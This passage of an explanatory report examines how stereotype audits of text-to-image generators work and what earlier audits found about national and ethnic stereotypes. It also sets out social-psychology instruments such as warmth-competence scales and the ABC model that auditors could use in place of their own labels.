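# Measuring national and ethnic stereotypes in image generators with instruments from social psychology

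## What a stereotype audit of an image generator measures

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written prompt. When the prompt names a nationality or an ethnic group, the picture often repeats a stereotype, a widely shared belief that members of a social group have a certain trait or look. A stereotype audit tests for this. The auditor gives the generator a set of prompts, scores the resulting pictures by some rule, and then makes a claim about how the generator depicts, for instance, Dutch people.

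Most auditors so far have made up their own prompts and labels. Social psychologists have long measured people's stereotypes with questionnaires they tested first. The best known ask about warmth and competence, roughly how friendly and how capable people think a group is. Such questionnaires might work for pictures too, but to judge that, one has to know what kind of product makes the pictures and what a stereotype consists of.

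### From prompt to picture

People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the November announcement of the company's current generator. Google's counterpart is Nano Banana 2.1, and Google began moving its Google Pics app to that model in mid-November, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026). Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 reached second place in August on Arena, a site where visitors vote on pictures without knowing which model made them, according to *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (钟, 2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena at the end of November was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in eleventh place, according to *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly summary of the site's rankings. A rival ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, also lists Grok Imagine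 Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI, Qwen-Image-2.1 from Alibaba and HunyuanImage 3.5 from Tencent. Arena's ranking reflects voters' taste, so a model's high place on it doesn't show whether its images contain stereotypes.

In many of these products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step known as prompt revision. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page of developer documentation, gives an example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter wears the scarf, and it adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm, neither of which the user requested. If the prompt had been about a Dutch person, the language model would have added the trait that an auditor of friendliness wants to score.

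Users usually cannot switch off this prompt rewriting. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) traces some cultural stereotyping to the revision itself and notes that developers can retrieve the revised prompt through a programming interface, while people on the ordinary website do not see it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page about the older generator DALL-E 3, adds that the rewriting is partly random, so one prompt can lead to different revisions. According to a second OpenAI developer guide, also titled *Image generation*, programmers can either call the image model directly or have a language model call it during a conversation. Two auditors who both report on "OpenAI's generator" may therefore have tested somewhat different systems.

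Newer products can do more than rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the system searches the web and reasons about the request while producing the image. A picture of a Dutch person might then depend partly on what a web search returned that day.

Most generators then draw the picture with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, as LLM Stats' *Best AI for Image Generation in 2026* explains. A text encoder steers the process by converting the prompt into a list of numbers. OpenAI's recent models instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. Unlike the DALL-E 3 series, they generate images within the language model itself, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page likewise describes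 Google's image models as built on Gemini, its general-purpose model. A stereotype that an audit finds may therefore come from text the model learned from as well as from pictures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists three filters. One checks the request before it reaches the image model, another checks all text and images that go in, and the last checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these filters with prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden images. For the version called Sunburst, they blocked 21.9% of the attempts and let a violating image through in 1.09%. The test covered nine policy categories, including hate but none specifically about stereotypes, and a picture of a Dutch farmer in clogs would presumably pass every check.

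The filters still affect an audit because they block some of the pictures it would score. Urman and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts to each of three generators and retried refused prompts up to five times, but they got only 8,808 pictures from DALL-E 3. The refusals fell disproportionately on political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, so an audit that scores only the returned pictures underrepresents those prompts.

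### The five parts of a stereotype

Computer scientists have given national stereotypes less attention than gender or racial ones. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, found 4,140 papers on language technology that mention stereotypes. Of these, 54.1% mention gender stereotypes, 25.8% racial stereotypes, and 16.4% stereotypes about region and nationality. Many such studies treat a stereotype as a group paired with a trait. Davani and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much and propose five parts: target group, attribute, association, perceiver and context.

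One example from Davani and colleagues is the belief that the Dutch are blunt. It comes from SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes that a language model generated and human annotators checked. The target group, meaning the group the belief is about, is the Dutch, and the attribute is bluntness. Davani and colleagues also record whether the target group has historically been marginalised, because stereotypes tend to do more harm to marginalised groups. They mark the Dutch as not marginalised. They code bluntness as high in competence and low in offensiveness, and leave warmth blank. Leaving warmth blank is debatable, since many people would call a blunt person a little cold.

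The association is the link between group and trait, and it is the part auditors most easily get wrong. Some associations have a statistical basis, which makes it hard to separate stereotypes from facts. Davani and colleagues also distinguish between associations that are common in a model's output and those that are common in what people in some society believe. An audit observes the output, so the auditor also needs evidence about people's beliefs to call a pattern in the pictures a stereotype. If a generator gave every Dutch person a red umbrella, the association would be very strong and a fault in the model, but it would not be a stereotype, because nobody believes that the Dutch carry red umbrellas.

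The perceiver is the person or group that holds or recognises the stereotype. For Dutch bluntness, the dataset lists Europeans as the perceivers. Most benchmarks omit the perceiver, but Davani and colleagues, citing the research behind SeeGULL, point out that people in different parts of the world know different stereotypes of the same nation. A Belgian could see a national cliché in a picture of a Dutch woman interrupting a meeting, while a viewer in Peru could see no stereotype in it.

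Context covers when and where people hold the belief, and the dataset or model in which a researcher found it. Stereotypes change, and some disappear. This part of the framework is harder to fill in than to state. Davani and colleagues' table of examples has columns for the target group, the attribute and the perceiver, but none for association or context, so it doesn't show when Europeans thought the Dutch were blunt, or how many did.

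### What a picture can show

Bluntness also illustrates a difficulty peculiar to images. Davani and colleagues observe that text can easily convey attributes such as "soft spoken" or "intelligent", while a still picture is less likely to. A picture can suggest poverty with a dusty street, but it cannot show bluntness directly. Viewers have to infer bluntness from something visible, such as a hard stare or a pointing finger. An audit of a trait like this therefore depends on inferences that may differ between viewers.

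Nationality is membership of a state or nation. Ethnicity concerns shared descent, language and custom, while race is a way of sorting people by supposed ancestry and appearance that varies from one society to another. Skin tone is the colour of the skin, which in a picture also depends on the lighting. None of the four determines the others. A Dutch citizen, for example, may have Frisian, Turkish or Surinamese ancestry, and any skin tone. Davani and colleagues warn more broadly about carrying one country's categories to another. They write that skin colour does not correlate with race or nationality in South Asia, so a test designed around American racial history would mislead there.

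The person in a generated picture does not exist, and so has no citizenship or ancestry. The only group membership an auditor can measure is perceived membership, the group to which a viewer would assign the person based on face, clothes and surroundings. If the prompt asks for Dutch people, an auditor can report that the generator produced mostly light-skinned people, but no one can check a claim that it produced few people of Surinamese descent.

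It also helps to distinguish composition (who appears in a set of images) from portrayal (how those people are shown). Two generators might each produce twenty pictures for the prompt "a Dutch person at work", ten of light-skinned people and ten of dark-skinned people. One shows everybody in an office, while the other shows the light-skinned people in offices and the dark-skinned people sweeping the street. An auditor who measured only composition would find no difference between the two generators. Conversely, a set might show only light-skinned men but portray each of them in an ordinary way.

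### From pictures to scores

Suppose the auditor wants to know how friendly the Dutch people in the pictures look. Two raters each score fifty pictures from 1 to 5. If one gives mostly 4s and the other mostly 2s, their average of 3 describes neither rater's view. This is a problem of reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements or different raters give the same score. The generator adds further variation, because each request produces a new picture and often a newly revised prompt. The auditor therefore can't learn much about the system from three pictures of Dutch people, even if the raters agree.

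Two raters can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. If both give a high mark for friendliness whenever the person in the image smiles, their scores are a reliable measure of smiling. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. It is much harder to establish than reliability because no single calculation settles it. An auditor would want to know, for example, whether the marks stay the same when only the lighting changes, and whether they correlate with other signs of perceived friendliness.

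Suppose the Dutch pictures average 3.1 for friendliness and the Italian ones 4.2 (the numbers are invented). The difference begins to look like a stereotype if Europeans surveyed about the two nations with the same items also rate Italians as much friendlier. Scores from such a survey are called norms. They record what a particular group of people thought at a particular time, not what Dutch or Italian people are really like. A generator whose scores closely follow the norms is reproducing a stereotype, so the match should not count in its favour. Comparing the order of the nations is safer than comparing the raw numbers, because people may use a five-point scale differently for a picture than for a whole country.

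Human raters are slow and cost money, so many auditors hand the scoring to software. One common tool is CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same with a piece of text. Its developers trained it on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption receive vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how similar two directions are is cosine similarity:

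cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths so that only direction counts. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the top line and the similarity are both zero. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. The arithmetic is the same for CLIP's vectors, which have hundreds of numbers.

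An auditor could score each Dutch picture by taking its similarity to the phrase "a friendly person" and subtracting its similarity to "an unfriendly person". An auditor could also compare pictures with each other, as Urman and colleagues did with pictures from prompts that named a country and pictures from the same prompts without one. They used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. A large distance means that naming the country changed the picture a lot, but it doesn't show what changed. Some change is to be expected, since a picture of a living room in Italy ought to differ from one generated without naming a country.

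An auditor can ask a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to describe a picture or to rate the person's friendliness from 1 to 5. Urman and colleagues chose the more cautious option. They had such a model describe each image in detail and analysed the vocabulary, without treating the descriptions as the truth about a culture. They acknowledge that these models have biases of their own, but argue that comparing countries with one another reduces the problem. Comparison does remove a bias that is the same for every country, such as overrating everyone's friendliness by the same amount, but not one that is specific to a country. If the model has learned the stereotype that the Dutch are cold, it will give pictures of Dutch people lower friendliness ratings, and the auditor will have no way to tell the rater's stereotype from the generator's. In Davani and colleagues' terms,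 the model has become the perceiver, and it is unclear whose beliefs it represents.

Auditors can produce very different reports from the same hundred pictures of Dutch people. One might count clogs and windmills, another might run the pictures through CLIP, and a third might give forty Germans a questionnaire that psychologists have tested. Each could publish the result as a measure of national stereotyping, but the results may not agree, so we need a way to judge which audit is the better measurement.

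## What audits with hand-picked prompts found and left open

Much of what researchers know about national stereotypes in generated images comes from audits with hand-picked prompts and labels. These audits did not use an instrument, which is a fixed set of items with tested rules for asking and scoring. They found faults that are hard to dispute, but it is less clear that they measured stereotypes.

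### The first audits of Stable Diffusion

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model with openly documented components. They completed the template "A photo of the face of" with ten descriptions (such as "an attractive person") and ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each prompt. A classifier labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States, where the training dataset was built, identified as white. All the pictured flight attendants looked female, although women make up only a slight majority of American flight attendants.

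Some prompts named a nationality. A request for an Ethiopian man and his car produced an image of poverty, but the same request for an American man did not. Adding "wealthy" to prompts that produced unwanted images of poverty did not always help.

Bianchi and colleagues chose to emphasize striking examples over statistics. They argue that nobody yet had a good theory of how these models behave, so close description had to come first. They also cite research suggesting that vivid examples of a harm often move people to act more than statistics do. That was a reasonable choice in 2022, although an example shows only that a fault can occur, not how often.

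Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used a more quantitative method. They started from "a front-facing photo of a person" and added one of six continents or 27 countries, sometimes with a gender. They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts, or 6,800 in total. To compare two prompts, they converted the images into CLIP vectors and averaged the cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs of one image from each prompt.

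Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of a person from Europe (similarity 0.71) or North America (0.68), and were much less like those of a person from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41). Its pictures of "a person from Oceania" resembled those of an Australian (0.77) or a New Zealander (0.74) much more than those of a Papua New Guinean (0.31). These results mostly concern composition, meaning whom the model depicted when the prompt didn't specify.

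Ghosh and Caliskan also unexpectedly found that Stable Diffusion sexualized women from some countries more than women from others. The model had returned some black images with a notice that the result was unsafe, so they ran the pictures through a detector of sexual content. The average probability of sexual content was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Scales of warmth and competence do not measure sexualization, so an audit that used only those scales would have missed this difference.

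### Sombreros, flags and skin tones

Later auditors asked for people doing ordinary things. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Person from Libya getting groceries", covering 16 countries and activities that included cooking, hiking, working and playing golf. They generated 25 Stable Diffusion images per prompt and measured how similar these were to images from prompts without the activity, such as "Person from Libya". The similarity stays high if the generator draws the same costume whatever the person is doing, instead of changing the clothes and surroundings to suit the activity.

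The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, which lie in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Colombia had the lowest score of the 13, at 0.63, still far above the 0.42 for Britain and Australia. The images showed Mexicans in sombreros playing football and going to work, and Egyptians on aeroplanes wearing the nemes, the headcloth of the pharaohs. When the researchers asked for Indigenous Americans in caps, Stable Diffusion still produced feathered headgear. Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, the exaggeration of certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy.

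Alsudais has also audited images of everyday activities on a wider scale. The newest version covers 206 nationalities and two generators, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Of its 2,060 images, 28.4% showed people in traditional attire. Alsudais found that prompt revision had inserted the word "traditional", which may account for some of the costumes.

Journalists have found similar faults. In 2023 the news site Rest of World asked the generator Midjourney for 100 images of an "American person", and every one contained an American flag, while none of the images for other nationalities contained any flag. Claudia Del Pozo, a consultant in Mexico, told the site that such pictures turn a whole culture into "just a cartoon". *Synthetic Fast Food?* (2026), an audit of how generative AI depicts European states, reports rural and often backward-looking scenes for Eastern and Central Europe and urban,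 if romanticised, ones for the West.

Studies like these are quick to do, and anyone can check the result by looking at the pictures. They also show a developer what to fix, such as the pharaohs' headcloths on the aeroplanes, much more clearly than a competence score of 2.8 would.

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) compared skin tones in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They took a list of 93 stigmatised identities, meaning ones that a society devalues, from earlier research by Pachankis and colleagues. Seven are ethnic, such as Native American and South Asian, and none is a nationality. With each version, they generated 50 pictures per identity and 50 of "a person". Software then located the skin in each picture and measured its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

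Average lightness for the stigmatised identities fell from 66.49 in version 1.5 to 57.49 in XL, a drop of 13.5%. Pictures of "a person" darkened almost as much, from 66.84 to 58.29, or about 12.8%, so most of the drop does not reflect a growing link between stigma and dark skin. Pictures of the seven ethnic identities, however, became 21.4% darker, well beyond the general trend.

Wilson and colleagues also measured how much skin tones vary within a set of pictures, using a colour difference scale on which 0 means identical, 100 means as different as black and white, and anything below 5 is hard to see. For the ethnic prompts, the average difference fell from 7.18 in version 1.5 to 5.04 in XL. According to the paper's abstract, skin tones are more uniform for ethnic identities than for other identities. This matches the results for version 1.5, where pictures of "a person" scored 7.98, but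 not those for XL, where they scored 4.79 and were slightly more uniform than the ethnic ones.

### When the wording changes the result

An auditor who writes "a person" could just as well have written "someone". Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested whether such choices affect the output of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, which the companies have since replaced. Balestri generated 400 images per model for each of four near-synonyms and used face-analysis software to classify the people's apparent gender. The table gives the percentage classified as men.

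| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |

GPT Image 1.5 draws almost only men when prompted with "a human being" but favours women when prompted with "someone", so an auditor's conclusion would depend on which prompt they chose. With 400 images per prompt, chance should shift the share of men or women by no more than about five percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference. For Gemini, all four prompts lead to the same conclusion.

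The wording mattered much less for race. The software classified 96.4% of all the faces as white, and the pattern was stable across the four prompts. Skin tone varied considerably with the wording in Gemini's images but barely changed in GPT's, the reverse of the earlier difference between the two models. An auditor who finds that synonyms make little difference for one generator and one trait therefore can't assume the same for others.

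*Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) cites work by Teo and colleagues in which even replacing "a person" with "one person" changed the demographic mix in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, and concludes that two audits of the same model can reach opposite verdicts on its fairness. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examines the same difficulty in language models, where it is unclear whether current bias scores reflect the model's behaviour or only the wording of the prompt.

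Gender bias also varies notably with the language of the prompt, as Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, using matched prompts they built in several languages. Grammar does not seem to be the main reason. French and Spanish distinguish male and female job titles in the same way, but switching from French to Spanish raised the bias substantially, according to TU Darmstadt's press release about the study, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes*.

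All these experiments concern gender, race or skin tone, and the evidence on nationality is more limited. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" because they reasonably thought "an Asian person" might confuse ethnicity with continent. None of their 136 prompts used the other wording, so their results can't show whether the choice mattered. Bianchi and colleagues tried other templates for their descriptions and occupations and reported similar results.

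Extreme results would probably survive a change of wording. A synonym for "American person" is unlikely to remove the flag from all 100 pictures. Small differences between nationalities are less reliable, especially in small samples. Alsudais's 2,060 images include ten per nationality, counting both generators. If, hypothetically, three of the ten Omanis and five of the ten Malians wore traditional dress, chance or a slightly different prompt could easily reverse the order.

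### Labels of the auditors' own making

Auditors also have to decide what counts as "traditional attire". A pharaoh's headcloth worn on an aeroplane is clearly an anachronism. Ghosh and colleagues found that pictures of people from Sudan kept showing white robes and turbans. They acknowledge that such clothing is common there because of climate and religion, but object that people in Sudan wear other things too. A label that records only whether clothing is traditional does not distinguish this ordinary dress from the pharaoh's headcloth.

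The auditors' own background may affect such judgements. Four researchers who all grew up in India wrote the exoticism study. They present their reading of the pictures as their own interpretation and invite readers to form another. Their openness about this doesn't show how far a Sudanese or Mexican rater would agree with them.

Ghosh and Caliskan checked their similarity scores against human judgement. They sorted pairs of pictures into five categories, from "Very Similar" to "Very Dissimilar", and report a kappa of 0.84, which is high for this measure of agreement corrected for chance. However, they did the sorting themselves and judged overall similarity, which can come from age, lighting or background as well as from a stereotype. The category boundaries also make small differences look large. "A person" scored 0.64 against "a man" and 0.59 against "a woman", which puts men in the top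 category and women in the one below.

Ghosh and Caliskan give a weak defence for using CLIP, which has known biases. They argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 relies on the same vectors, but Wilson and colleagues, who include both Ghosh and Caliskan, note that version 2.1 replaced CLIP with a different encoder, OpenCLIP. Sharing an encoder would not help anyway, because its biases would affect both the pictures and the scores.

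Measurements that look physical have similar problems. Balestri's software corrected for lighting and masked out eyes and lips before measuring skin tone, but many of the women in the pictures wore blusher, which made their skin register as redder and darker. Make-up may therefore explain part of the apparent link between gender and skin tone.

### Missing norms

Wilson and colleagues interpret their main result in two ways. They welcome the darker skin tones in Stable Diffusion XL as a move away from the light-skinned default that earlier audits criticised, but they also warn that the change ties dark skin more closely to stigma. An auditor cannot choose between these interpretations from the measurements alone. To tell whether a darker picture of a Native American is more stereotyped, the auditor would also need to know what people expect a Native American to look like.

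Surveys of people's beliefs would supply such norms, but the hand-picked studies usually compare pictures with each other, or with official statistics. Bianchi and colleagues used American labour figures. A newer audit, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), compares the racial make-up of pictures with the US census for prompts that mention a surname, an occupation or a place. It uses total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of percentages and halves the sum:

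TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the pictures and qᵢ its share in the census. Suppose a generator draws 90% white and 10% Black people for a job whose census shares are 70% and 30%. The differences are 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is half their sum, 0.2. A perfect match gives 0, and two sets with no group in common give 1.

The closest generators, Flux Schnell and Imagen-4 Fast, averaged 0.310 and 0.312. The models were all relatively accurate for software developers, the occupation for which Bianchi and colleagues had found a large distortion in 2022. Across all occupational prompts, however, Imagen-4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20%.

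A census is a good standard for judging the composition of generated images, but it doesn't measure people's beliefs. There are often no statistics for judging how images portray people. No statistical office counts how many Mexicans wear a sombrero to work, for example, though auditors can safely call the sombreros a distortion because it is common knowledge that very few do. Common knowledge can't establish whether images make Romanians look less capable than Germans.

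### Results that do not add up

The two audits of everyday activities show how hard it is to combine such findings. Alsudais reports that 28.4% of images contain traditional attire, while Ghosh and colleagues report average similarities of 0.74 and 0.40, and no formula converts one measure into the other. The audits also differ in their generators, countries and number of images per prompt. Both found that generators overuse national costume, which makes that finding more credible, but nobody could use their results to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro Preview overuses it less than Stable Diffusion.

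Audits that use the same statistic can still be hard to compare. Ghosh and Caliskan and the later exoticism study both average the cosine similarity of CLIP vectors, but similar scores have opposite implications in the two studies. In the earlier study, the 0.41 between "a person" and "a person from Asia" suggests that Asians fall outside the generator's default depiction of a person. In the later one, the 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia is a favorable result, because it suggests that the people shown change clothes to suit what they are doing. Averaging the two scores would therefore be misleading.

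*Position* argues that a reported gap is neither reproducible nor comparable without the prompts and generation settings. Publishing these would let others repeat an audit, but results from different audits still could not be combined if each audit used different labels. To make that possible, auditors would have to ask the same questions and score the answers in the same way, as psychologists do when they give one questionnaire to many groups of people.

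## Choosing an instrument from social psychology

Psychologists have asked people about national and ethnic stereotypes since the 1930s, and several of their instruments could replace an auditor's own labels. The instruments differ mainly in whether respondents tick words on a list, rate a group on fixed traits, arrange groups by similarity, or write down whatever comes to mind. All of these rely on what people report, unlike the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how fast people sort words and pictures.

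### Ticking adjectives

The oldest candidate is the adjective checklist that Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly published in 1933. They gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and asked which ones were typical of each of ten national and ethnic groups, including Germans, Italians and Turks. The students then marked the five that seemed most typical of each group.

The percentage of students who marked a word shows how widely they shared that part of the stereotype. To measure overall agreement, Katz and Braly counted the fewest adjectives that account for half of all the marks a group received. This number ranges from 2.5, if every student marks the same five words, to 42, if the marks are spread evenly over the list.

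The students agreed so closely that Katz and Braly doubted personal contact with the groups could be the only cause. They thought such prejudice was largely a public attitude towards a group's name. Their checklist therefore suits image generators, since prompts often contain little more than a group's name.

Researchers repeated the study at Princeton about every 20 years (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002, *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*). Over the decades, the stereotypes mostly became more favourable and the students agreed less on them. Few other instruments offer such a long record for the same nations. The word list is dated, but a dissertation by Gallagher (2021) updates it for groups in America today.

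An auditor could show raters pictures of Dutch people and have them tick adjectives from a checklist. The results would be concrete but hard to compare across nations. If raters mostly tick "industrious" for one nation and "musical" for another, the checklist has no common scale on which to place the two. Raters are also limited to the words on the list.

### Warmth and competence

Fiske and colleagues wanted a common scale for describing stereotypes of different groups. Their stereotype content model holds that these stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. Fiske and colleagues argue that people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and whether the stranger can act on those intentions (competence).

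In the questionnaire that Fiske and colleagues revised after their first study, the warmth items are friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured and sincere. The competence items are competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skillful. Respondents rate a group on each word from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and the ratings are averaged to give the warmth and competence scores. Respondents are told that the researchers want to know how American society views the group, not what they personally believe. This focuses their answers on shared beliefs and makes it easier for them to admit to knowing an unflattering stereotype.

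The revision shows that testing an instrument can expose flaws that an auditor who makes up labels and uses them once would not find. The first competence scale included "competitive" and "independent". Groups that scored high on it also tended to score high on a separate scale of competition with other groups, which the theory did not predict. Fiske and colleagues suspected that those two words caused the correlation, and it disappeared when they replaced them.

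Testing also shows whether the items belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. For k items with an average correlation of r with one another, its standardised form is:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.6 have a reliability of 3.6/4, or 0.90, while two such items have a reliability of only 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. The warmth scale's reliability was 0.90 and the competence scale's was 0.94. An auditor who scores pictures only on the words "warm" and "competent" drops most of the items that made these scales reliable.

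For the revised survey, 148 students in Massachusetts rated 25 groups that other people had named as important in American society. One group, drug dealers, scored so low on warmth that Fiske and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Seventeen of the remaining 24 groups fell into the four combinations of high and low warmth and competence. The table gives their average scores and the emotion the model predicts for each combination. The last column comes from the BIAS map, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick's extension of the model in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*. The map distinguishes active behaviour, such as protecting or attacking a group, from passive behaviour, such as tolerating or neglecting it.

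| Stereotype | Examples from the survey | Competence | Warmth | Emotion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people, students, Christians | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration | Active and passive help |
| Warm, less competent | Elderly people, disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | Pity | Active help, passive harm |
| Competent, less warm | Asians, Jews, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | Envy | Passive help, active harm |
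| Neither | Poor people, homeless people | 1.97 | 2.42 | Contempt | Active and passive harm |

The warmth score of 3.23 for groups such as Asians and Jews is above the middle of the scale, so "low" warmth here only means lower than that of other groups in the same survey. An auditor therefore cannot use a fixed cutoff to call a nation's pictures cold.

The remaining seven groups, including Hispanics, Muslims and Native Americans, scored in the middle on both dimensions. A middle score can mean that people have no clear stereotype of a group, or that they have two opposite ones. In an early study, Black Americans fell in the middle, but when Fiske and colleagues asked about Black professionals and poor Black people separately, the professionals scored high on competence and the poor people scored low. A generator has to give a person particular clothes and surroundings, which suggest a class,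 so the norms for a whole nation may fit none of its pictures.

Another sample of 55 students rated the emotions, and the predictions mostly held. Pity was strongest for the elderly and disabled (3.66 out of 5), and envy was strongest for the competent but less warm groups (2.58). The poor and homeless attracted the most contempt (2.50), but they attracted more pity than contempt (3.39). Fifty of the 55 students were women, so the exact figures may not hold for Americans in general.

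### Status and competition

The model also includes an explanation of where stereotypes come from. Under this explanation, people regard high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own for resources as cold. In the revised survey, a group's perceived status and perceived competence correlated at 0.98. The correlation is this high partly because averaging over many respondents removes individual differences, but it still averaged 0.88 within single respondents' answers. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.64 across groups and only −0.31 within respondents, so the link between competition and coldness has weaker support.

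There is also some experimental evidence, summarised in W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Stereotype Content Model*. Participants read about an invented immigrant group, so they could not have known anything about it beyond what they read. They judged the group competent if its members had been economically successful in their country of origin, and warm if that country had a reputation for cooperation.

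The correlation of 0.98 between status and competence suggests that the two may be the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that prestigious jobs and economic success are conceptually different from skill, and that people could have seen high-status groups as undeserving. This is a fair defence for a survey, but it is weaker for pictures. A photograph can show a suit or an expensive car directly, while a viewer has to guess whether the driver is intelligent. When Stable Diffusion drew an Ethiopian man and his car as poor, raters might well have given him a low competence score because he looked poor, so the auditor would have measured poverty instead of competence.

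Nations fit the model fairly well. On W. W. Norton's map of how Europeans see one another, Germany and the United Kingdom rank highest in competence and lowest in warmth. The Netherlands is in a larger group of countries seen as competent but less warm, while Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland are seen as warm but less competent. The Dutch rate themselves higher on both dimensions than other Europeans rate them. American respondents place the Irish among the groups that are both warm and competent, so an auditor using American norms would reach different conclusions about pictures of Irish people than one using European norms.

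### Traditional or modern

In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected that respondents asked only about warmth and competence cannot show that they think in other terms. The researchers ran seven studies with 4,451 participants to find the dimensions that people use without prompting.

Their central method was to ask people, without mentioning any trait, to arrange the names of groups on a screen so that similar groups were close together. Koch (2016), in *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, tested this method on 40 everyday words and found a correlation of 0.84 between the distances on the screen and ordinary similarity ratings. To interpret an arrangement of groups, researchers also collect trait ratings and look for the traits that best account for the distances.

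Two dimensions emerged from the arrangements. The first was agency, which here includes socioeconomic success, and the second was beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, which is close to warmth, did not emerge as a separate dimension. Instead, groups with average agency and average beliefs seemed high in communion, while extreme ones, such as managers, homeless people, punks and religious people, seemed low. The initials give the ABC model its name. Its rating scale consists of 16 pairs of opposites:

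| Dimension | Trait pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency | powerless–powerful, dominated–dominating, low status–high status, poor–wealthy, unconfident–confident, unassertive–competitive |
| Beliefs | traditional–modern, religious–science-oriented, conventional–alternative, conservative–liberal |
| Communion | untrustworthy–trustworthy, dishonest–sincere, cold–warm, threatening–benevolent, repellent–likable, egoistic–altruistic |

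For image audits, the beliefs dimension may be the most useful part of the model. Much of what auditors have found with hand-picked prompts, such as the sombreros and the pharaohs' headcloths, concerns whether people look traditional or modern. Neither warmth nor competence has an item for this, so a smiling man in a sombrero could score high on warmth and average on competence, and nothing in the results would look unusual. The traditional–modern scale would capture the difference, and researchers have also used it to ask people about groups.

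Another advantage of the agency pairs is that "poor–wealthy" explicitly measures wealth, which pictures show, whereas an audit with the competence scale could pick up wealth by accident.

### Friendly is not the same as honest

Other psychologists divide warmth into two facets, friendliness (friendly, sociable) and morality (trustworthy, sincere), and competence into two more, ability (competent, efficient) and assertiveness (assertive, confident). *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues) reports that statistical tests support this division in English, French, German, Polish and Chinese. How favourably people evaluate others depends more on morality than on friendliness, and more on ability than on assertiveness.

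An auditor might want to measure the facets of warmth separately, because a stereotype can raise one and lower another. For example, Davani and colleagues left warmth blank for the stereotype that the Dutch are blunt. A blunt person is honest but not very friendly, so the average of those two facets could come out near the middle.

Pictures probably also show some facets better than others. A smile suggests friendliness and an upright posture can suggest confidence, but honesty and intelligence have no comparable visible sign. If a generator made Italians smile more than Germans, the Italians' average warmth score would rise even if raters trusted both groups equally. An auditor who reports the four facets separately can at least see which ones changed.

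### Letting people use their own words

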